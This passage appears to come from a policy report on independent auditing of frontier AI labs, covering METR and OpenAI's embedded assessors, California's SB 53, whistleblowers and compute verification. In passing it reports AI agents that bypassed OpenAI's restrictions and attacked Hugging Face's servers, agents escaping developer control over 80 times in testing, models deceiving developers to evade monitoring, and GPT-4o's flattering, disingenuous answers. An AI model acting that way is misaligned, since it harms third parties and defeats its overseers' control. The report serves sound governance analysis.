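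Payment moved in the other direction for credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors, who wanted accurate grades, used to pay the agencies. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower grades while only Moody's charged issuers, but the gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's charged them too. Standard & Poor's raised its grades only for bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, such as those likely to bring in larger fees.

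### Where reputation kept auditors honest

Some auditors report accurately even though their clients pay them. In a 2003 paper, Daniel Covitz and Paul Harrison, economists at the US Federal Reserve, examined about 2,000 changes in bond ratings. If rating agencies had been protecting their best clients, they would have delayed downgrading them, and those clients' bond prices would have fallen well before the downgrades. Covitz and Harrison found no such pattern and concluded that the agencies cared mainly about their reputations. Mark DeFond and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about accountants in 2002, after finding that auditors who earned large consulting fees from a struggling company were no less likely to warn that it might fail.

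Rating agencies' concern for their reputations did not prevent a disaster in mortgage securities. According to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006. One likely reason is that a few banks arranged a large share of the mortgage deals, whereas ordinary corporate bonds came from thousands of companies, so no single client mattered much. Mistakes about ordinary bonds also came to light regularly, as companies defaulted.

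AI auditing looks more like the mortgage business. There are few frontier developers, so losing one as a client would hurt an evaluator badly. A mistaken safety finding may go unnoticed for years, or until something terrible happens.

### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic, partly so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR as the first. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can use internal systems much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

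These are better terms than METR had before. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of the evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June. Anthropic could have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers its August risk report.

METR's first report under the new approach, published on 5 November, estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but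 would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since the report was about how Anthropic builds models quickly. Anthropic did not redact METR's main conclusions.

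By contrast, Anthropic removed nothing from the review it could have vetoed. That review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, while METR's staff inside the company had seen much more information that a rival would want. Deeper access may therefore make an auditor's conclusions better informed but harder for outsiders to check. METR has the right to announce redactions and explain whether its conclusions depended on the missing evidence, so readers can at least learn when they are relying on evidence they cannot see.

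The report was not a very hard test of METR's independence. It alarmed people who worry about AI building its own successors, but rapid progress isn't necessarily bad news for a company about to sell shares. It also didn't cover whether Anthropic had kept its promises, which Amodei had said evaluators would check as part of their role. If METR reported just before a launch that Anthropic had broken its own safety policy, that would show more about how both sides behave under pressure.

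Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already argued in September that METR could not do the job because it had too few staff, Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at will, and its people were too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. He is right that these ties would trouble a financial regulator, but they are not evidence that METR has softened a finding, and the people who understand frontier models best tend to know each other.

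Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Its choice of Accenture as another evaluator is harder to fit with this principle. Accenture, a consulting firm, has had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, under which it trains its staff to use Claude and sells services built on it. The partnership is a small part of Accenture's very large business, so Accenture hardly depends on Anthropic, but it would still have a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing a partner. Anthropic's other evaluators also have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

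### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman made a promise similar to Amodei's in September. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

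- Apollo Research is studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and plans another test of its monitoring.
- Transluce is reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

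*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The pilot's terms are the most detailed on how unfavourable findings are handled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from unverified claims, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to show that it cut corners. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

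Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish which requests it made and which OpenAI turned down. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks.

The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the Hugging Face breach came mainly from such a model. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that testing finished models could not have caught that incident. If Transluce found a similar problem in a similar model under the present terms, it could not tell the public, but it would tell the Safety and Security Committee,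 which gets the complete report. This is much better than reporting only to the managers whose work Transluce is assessing, because the committee can act on the finding.

Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. It writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. A firm that might sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, though refusing that much money suggests Goodfire values its independence.

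| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four and approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Pay | None, but free use of models | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A separate agreed scope for each organisation |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
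| Removal | Anthropic controls the access and could end it | Apollo's pilot ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks, unless OpenAI agrees to more |

OpenAI's arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

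Short pilots are a sensible way to begin, but with them OpenAI never has to dismiss an assessor, because it can let the agreement run out. Transluce expects a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not yet settled the terms, so Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating for the next one.

### Rules for independence

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, in either direction. They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they check.

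Financial auditing has specific rules of this kind. American law forbids auditors to own shares in a client. It also bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's finance chief worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. Under the accounting profession's international ethics code, a firm that gets more than 15% of its fees from one large public client for two years running must take precautions, and after five years it normally has to resign.

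That last rule would be hard to meet in AI. An auditing firm that worked only for the six signatories of the Accord and earned the same from each would get about 17% of its income from each client, which is over the limit. A specialist AI auditor would need other kinds of customers, donors, or payment from a common fund.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state how much confidence their findings deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels.

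| Level | What it means | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice in early 2026, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Now; proposed as a baseline for frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted and a wider review | Needs further research |
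| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Needs further research |

METR's work at Anthropic seems to be moving from level 1 towards level 2, since it used interviews and internal data on computing and staffing, but it addressed one question rather than the whole company. Transluce's pilot is narrower still. None of the present arrangements comes close to ruling out deception, so the reliability of even a very positive report from an excellent evaluator would depend on the company having been fairly honest.

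Findings would also expire when the facts behind them changed, because a company can alter its models within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to supervise the auditors, modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Staff from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. This is a conflict of interest because all three organisations could benefit if its advice were followed, though they would also face more scrutiny and stricter rules.

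### The auditors the Accord calls for

Each of the Accord's six signatories has agreed to engage an outside auditor by the end of December 2026. Each company chooses its own auditor, so it can hire a demanding evaluator such as METR, or a firm that has never tested a frontier model and hopes for more work.

It isn't clear what standard these auditors will use. The companies' own minimum standards are due a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor, so an auditor who starts on time may have little to check the company against. Once the standards are published, auditors could face the same problem as the certifiers of Responsible Care, who could confirm only that a company had followed the code.

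Outsiders may never see the results, since Stan lists no commitment to publish them. The Accord's plan thus resembles Gujarat's old system, in which the plant picked the auditor. It lacks even the two threats that existed in Gujarat: a dishonest auditor could lose its certificate, and the regulator could shut off a plant's power.

Companies can do better than the Accord requires. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, and Anthropic links its work with METR to the same pledge. Both arrangements provide for public reports. If the other four signatories hire auditors on weaker terms, they can claim to have complied just as fully.

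### Too few auditors to choose from

The obvious objection to strict independence rules is that hardly anyone could meet them. Few organisations can judge whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities, so developers keep turning to the same ones. METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and now has people working on both Anthropic and OpenAI. Six evaluators are supposed to understand the work of thousands of people.

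Refusing payment solves only part of the problem, because evaluators also need access. An organisation that publishes a harsh report and is not invited back can no longer evaluate that company's models, and it may also lose the donors who funded the work. An auditor in Gujarat could turn to hundreds of other plants. An evaluator of frontier AI might have only five other companies to try, and they might also refuse access after reading the report.

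The Gujarat reforms suggest a way to reduce this dependence without excluding the experts. Developers could pay into a common fund, at a rate set years in advance, so that none could cut an evaluator's income after a bad result. If six companies each paid $20 million a year, the fund could employ 240 people at $500,000 each. This would also help with the shortage, because people are more likely to train for a profession with secure jobs.

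A third party could assign evaluators from an accredited list. A company could object to a particular person on security grounds, with reasons, but could not choose its own evaluator. Evaluators would no longer have to please a company to work there again. Finding a suitable third party is hard. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could assign evaluators, but its founders would be among the companies under review. A government agency would be more independent of the companies, but it might come under political pressure and has its own shortage of experts.

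Repeat checks would discourage evaluators from being careless or lenient. If an evaluator misreports five of 50 tests and a second team repeats 10 of the 50, chosen at random, the second team has about a 69% chance of catching at least one of the five. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that the first team tested. Repeat checks would work well for test scores, much as they did for smoke readings, but less well for judgements such as whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, because two honest teams could disagree. Paying a bonus for accuracy on such judgements would also be difficult, because nobody has a correct answer to compare them with.

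OpenAI could try a simple version of repeat checking without waiting for a fund or a new institution. It already has four assessors, but it has mostly assigned them different subjects, so readers can't easily compare their conclusions. If METR and Apollo Research separately assessed the same training run and each published its conclusions, outsiders would get a first idea of how much a safety finding depends on the assessor.

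## What would let outsiders check compliance?

No law now in force lets outsiders see most of what happens inside an AI developer before it releases a model. California and the EU can punish a company for breaking its own safety framework, but only if someone discovers the breach. The table lists the main ways someone could discover one.

| Means | Hidden facts it can reveal | Who learns them | What a determined company could still conceal |
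|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and reports | Which risks the company assessed, and a summary of the results | Everyone | Weak testing, and results it left out |
| Confidential reports to government | Risks from models that only staff use | A government office | Anything it chose not to assess |
| Staff who speak out | Warnings, and why managers overrode them | Officials, or the public through the press | Projects that few staff know about |
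| Incident reports | Failures that the company noticed | A government office | Failures below the legal threshold |
| Lawsuits | Internal emails and records | The court, and often the public later | Whatever nobody wrote down |
| Technical records | Whether the tested model is the released one; how large a training run was | Whoever holds the records | Tests and machines it never declared |

### When a company's own rules become law

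California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 calculations to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Each company chooses the commitments in its framework, but breaking them is illegal. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance, unless they were made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

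With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It can cut trade secrets and security details if it describes what kind of material it cut and why. It must keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

A company can still change a promise it finds inconvenient. SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change, so the company could apparently weaken a promise, release a model and explain the change afterwards.

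| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Main threshold | 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue | The same | 10^25 calculations |
| Who receives non-public reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |
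| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher |

The EU's code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that follows the code sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, while the public may get only a summary. The office can also demand documents and test a model itself, which no California agency can do under SB 53. Most large American developers signed the code, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show how it complies.

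SB 53's top fine is far smaller than the EU's. It is $1 million, which the smallest company with full duties under the law takes in about every 18 hours. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly bill analysis. In the earlier example, a developer gained $50 million by skipping its tests, so a $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. An EU fine could reach $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, which would deter the same breach if the chance of detection were above about 8%.

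There is little record of enforcement so far. The EU gained the power to fine developers only a few months ago. No penalty under California's SB 53 had become public by early December 2026, although the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law several times.

In its first complaint, in February, the Midas Project said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for in models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also act on its own for long periods. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI conceded the framework's wording was "ambiguous". SB 53 can make a company keep its promises but can't ensure that they are clearly worded.

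The second complaint concerns risk tiers. In the Frontier Governance Framework, its separate legal document from May, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in preview, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without giving a tier for any of them. The reports on these models instead used the Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

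OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices fit the regulations. It may have assigned the tiers privately. But the law requires it to publish summaries of the assessments it makes under its framework, so outsiders such as the Midas Project could see that the tiers were missing. If OpenAI had published a tier based on a careless test, they would not have been able to detect the problem.

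That second kind of breach is harder to catch. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that favours stronger AI regulation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, tips from staff and the attorney general's suspicions.

### Reports that only officials see

SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. Under the enacted version, the summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

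Some of this secrecy is reasonable. But the office sees the company's own summary of an assessment it designed. If the assessment was shallow, the summary will be too, and the researchers and journalists who might notice never read it.

The federal government's arrangement is even more secretive. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework that gives federal officials access to frontier models before wider release. They could learn what a model can do while there is still time to delay its release. But the government has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know what officials test for, what result would worry them or what a company has agreed to do about it. If a company says it passed the review, outsiders can't tell whether the review was demanding or perfunctory.

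In September, a coalition ranging from free-market groups to consumer advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that parts of it might have to stay confidential, but wanted its standards, requirements and structure made public. They also worried that rules known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Publishing the standards would not reveal any company's test results, so the security argument for keeping the whole document private is weak.

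### Staff who speak out

Employees can reveal things that no published report contains, such as who objected to a launch and what managers replied. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company and share those reports with directors at least every quarter. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and that the company may have to pay the legal fees.

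These protections have several gaps:

- They cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill.
- They cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people in the company with the power to act. They don't cover a conversation with a journalist or an outside evaluator.
- A "catastrophic" risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who merely thinks that monitoring is sloppy would have to connect it to a disaster of that size, or to a broken promise in the framework.

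Other laws fill some of the gaps. New York's general whistleblower statute protects employees in any industry who report illegal or dangerous conduct, and in August 2026 the EU extended its whistleblower rules to cover breaches of the AI Act. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November, American securities law has also protected its staff who report that the company misled shareholders.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees, which became public on 1 October 2026, shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine it. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped lead the company's work on documented safety arguments.

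OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

The three answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and describe what they think lay behind each dismissal:

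- Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still writing its rules for such work during the investigation.
- Wang says OpenAI blamed her for accessing an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
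- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable to human monitors. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and that board members and executives knew about the work.

These accounts don't directly contradict OpenAI's, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing valuable safety work, and a company has to be able to enforce such rules. But OpenAI hasn't said publicly which rule each dismissed employee broke, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have dismissed a sales manager for the same thing. Either way, remaining employees have a reason to be more careful around outside evaluators.

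SB 53 might not have helped the three even if their account is entirely right, because it does not protect disclosures to METR or rival developers. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A law could do the same by protecting whatever employees tell an accredited evaluator. The company could still limit a sensitive project to a handful of people who all want it to go ahead.

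### An incident that nobody had to report

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An official from the office told a state hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, even though, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, some 700 AI agents joined the attack on the company's servers.

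Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why developers don't have to report some security incidents. The law lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

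The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, which might count as deception, or they might simply have used every available means to finish the task. The condition about the test's purpose was arguably met, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to establish is that a break-in with no injuries and limited financial damage demonstrated a higher risk of mass casualties. New York and Illinois define incidents the same way, so their laws have the same gap.

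The definition is also circular in practice, because officials would need details of an incident to decide whether it was serious enough to report, but they get those details only if the company reports it. Even then, the law requires little more than a date and a short description.

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report surprising events that reveal advanced capabilities or failed safeguards, whether or not anyone was hurt. They also want regular reports on unreleased models, with a minimum standard for risk assessments. Without that standard, a company that must report what its assessments find has a reason to assess less. Finally, they suggest giving officials the power to investigate, since nobody can list in advance every question an accident will raise.

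In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, after opposing the bill earlier (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A wider duty to report still wouldn't reveal failures that the company doesn't notice. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

### Lawsuits and the price of candour

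California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the breach in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies.

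According to the complaint, the investigation led OpenAI to admit to Bonta's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Outsiders had known of only a few such cases. The complaint says the state otherwise obtained only public material, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, a well-funded company can withhold information for months even from a state with subpoena power, though a judge can now order OpenAI to produce more.

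OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major developer had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a court to change how the company works and take away any profits from the practices he calls risky, which could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's fines.

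Several other suits cite companies' own statements against them. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), over harm to a ChatGPT user, quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers, along with a warning from its safety researchers that products had taken priority over safety. Florida is suing under its deceptive practices law and wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, according to the complaint from the Florida Department of Legal Affairs. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five developers to block further work on the most advanced models, citing company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

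None of these cases had produced a judgment by early December, and the allegations may fail. But the cases still make hiding a breach riskier, because a company can no longer assume that bad press is the only consequence of a broken promise.

They also discourage honesty. If plaintiffs can quote every admission, lawyers will advise companies to admit less and to replace specific promises with vague ones that courts tend to treat as mere advertising. American aviation partly addresses this problem. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake to NASA's confidential reporting system can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though not for an accident or a crime. An AI law could similarly reduce the fine for a breach that a company reports before anyone else finds it. The reduction would have to be large enough to encourage reporting, but not so large that a company could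 break its promises freely and then confess.

### Records that are hard to fake

A developer could prove some things without asking anyone to trust it. For example, to show that it released the same model it tested, it could compute a hash of the model's weights before testing (a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single weight) and deposit it with an outside body, which records the date. After the release, an inspector computes the hash of the model on the company's servers and compares the two. The developer can also deposit a hash of each test log, and include the previous log's hash in the next one, so that it can't remove or rewrite an entry without being detected.

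This technology is cheap and decades old. It would show when the tests took place and whether the company changed the model afterwards, which are two of the hidden facts in the first section. It wouldn't show that the tests were good or that the company had logged them all, because the company could run a test privately, dislike the result, and only then start the official log.

Monitoring computing power can help outsiders detect whether a company is training something it hasn't declared. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so they are hard to hide completely. Cloud providers can already see how much computing a customer uses. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a hash of the weights they are training, and that inspectors check a random sample of chips against the developer's declared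 runs. If a secret run used 1% of a company's chips, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one used in that run. But they would need a complete list of the chips, and nobody operates such an inspection system at the scale of a frontier developer.

Measuring training alone also misses a growing share of the danger. *Beyond Training*, a taxonomy published in September 2026, points out that a developer can make a smaller model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. An ability that would otherwise take 10^26 calculations in training might then take only 10^24, far below the thresholds in California and the EU.

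The taxonomy's author, Samar Ansari, therefore rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use. For 15 of them, the underlying technology is already in commercial production. This sounds encouraging, but Ansari finds that the ratings hold only if the company running the model cooperates. An uncooperative one could tamper with the evidence or lie about which model it is running. No mechanism was adequate against a highly capable state. (The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.)

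Technical tools for verifying compliance are poorly suited to self-regulation. If the developer owns the machines, keeps the logs and holds the cryptographic keys, outsiders still have to trust that it used them properly. Some modern chips can sign a statement about which software they ran, but in October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server, as a developer has to its own, could forge such statements using equipment that cost under $1,000. Someone other than the developer would have to hold the records and inspect the machines, and under a purely voluntary scheme the developer can refuse them access.

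Cloud providers are obvious candidates to check developers' compliance, but the largest ones have ties to the companies they would watch. Google and Amazon own large stakes in Anthropic, and Google develops frontier models itself. A public agency or a body that developers fund jointly but don't control would be more credible.

### The case against compulsion

Laws that require companies to be more transparent have drawbacks. Staff who write reports for several governments have less time to improve safeguards, and a rushed assessment can be worse than a late one. Fixed rules also become outdated, as the computing thresholds already have.

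Security is a harder problem, because every inspector with access to a model's weights or training methods is another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. In the paper on pauses between countries, Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country. AI developers can reduce but not eliminate this danger by letting inspectors work only on the company's premises, or by releasing hashes of files instead of the files themselves.

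Mandatory rules may also protect the leading companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but 4% for one that earns $500 million. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who made a similar point about OpenAI's request for a tougher SB 53, which could help the company keep its lead by hindering competitors. SB 53 limits this effect by reserving its heaviest duties for developers above the revenue threshold, but a rival just above it still bears a larger burden relative to its size.

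Dario Amodei accepts some of these drawbacks in the law he outlines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside AI companies. The government could block a risky training run, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

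The plan would reveal facts that SB 53 mostly leaves hidden. An evaluator inside the company could see whether staff were using a new model before the waiting period ended, which an outsider couldn't tell from its published reports. Many evaluators want legal backing for this kind of work. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) describes a letter with over 200 signatures calling for the conditions for credible evaluation to be increasingly standardised, codified and enforced. Even with legal backing, someone would have to decide where "testing" a model ends and using it for research begins, and a company in a hurry could pass off research use as testing.

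*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Anthropic would find the rules easier to afford than a start-up would. But the waiting period and the power to block training would first affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The charge fits the assessments and inspections better, because every developer covered by the law would have to pay for them.

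People also worry that officials could use the power to block training against a company they disliked, or decline to use it against one they favoured. If the government kept its criteria private, as it has kept the June framework, the public could not tell whether it was applying them fairly.

Foreign competition may be the most serious objection. In Gan's two-country model, a delay before new AI models can be used for research, much like the one Amodei proposes, lowers the leading country's own risk of catastrophe. But if the other country keeps racing, global risk rises, because the delay slows the leader late in the race, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. The inputs are illustrative, so this result is a reason for caution rather than a forecast. An agreement binding both countries would avoid the problem if each could afford to monitor the other. In the main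 example, halving the cost of monitoring keeps such an agreement workable for about 32 months instead of 19, while doubling the cost makes it unworkable from the start.
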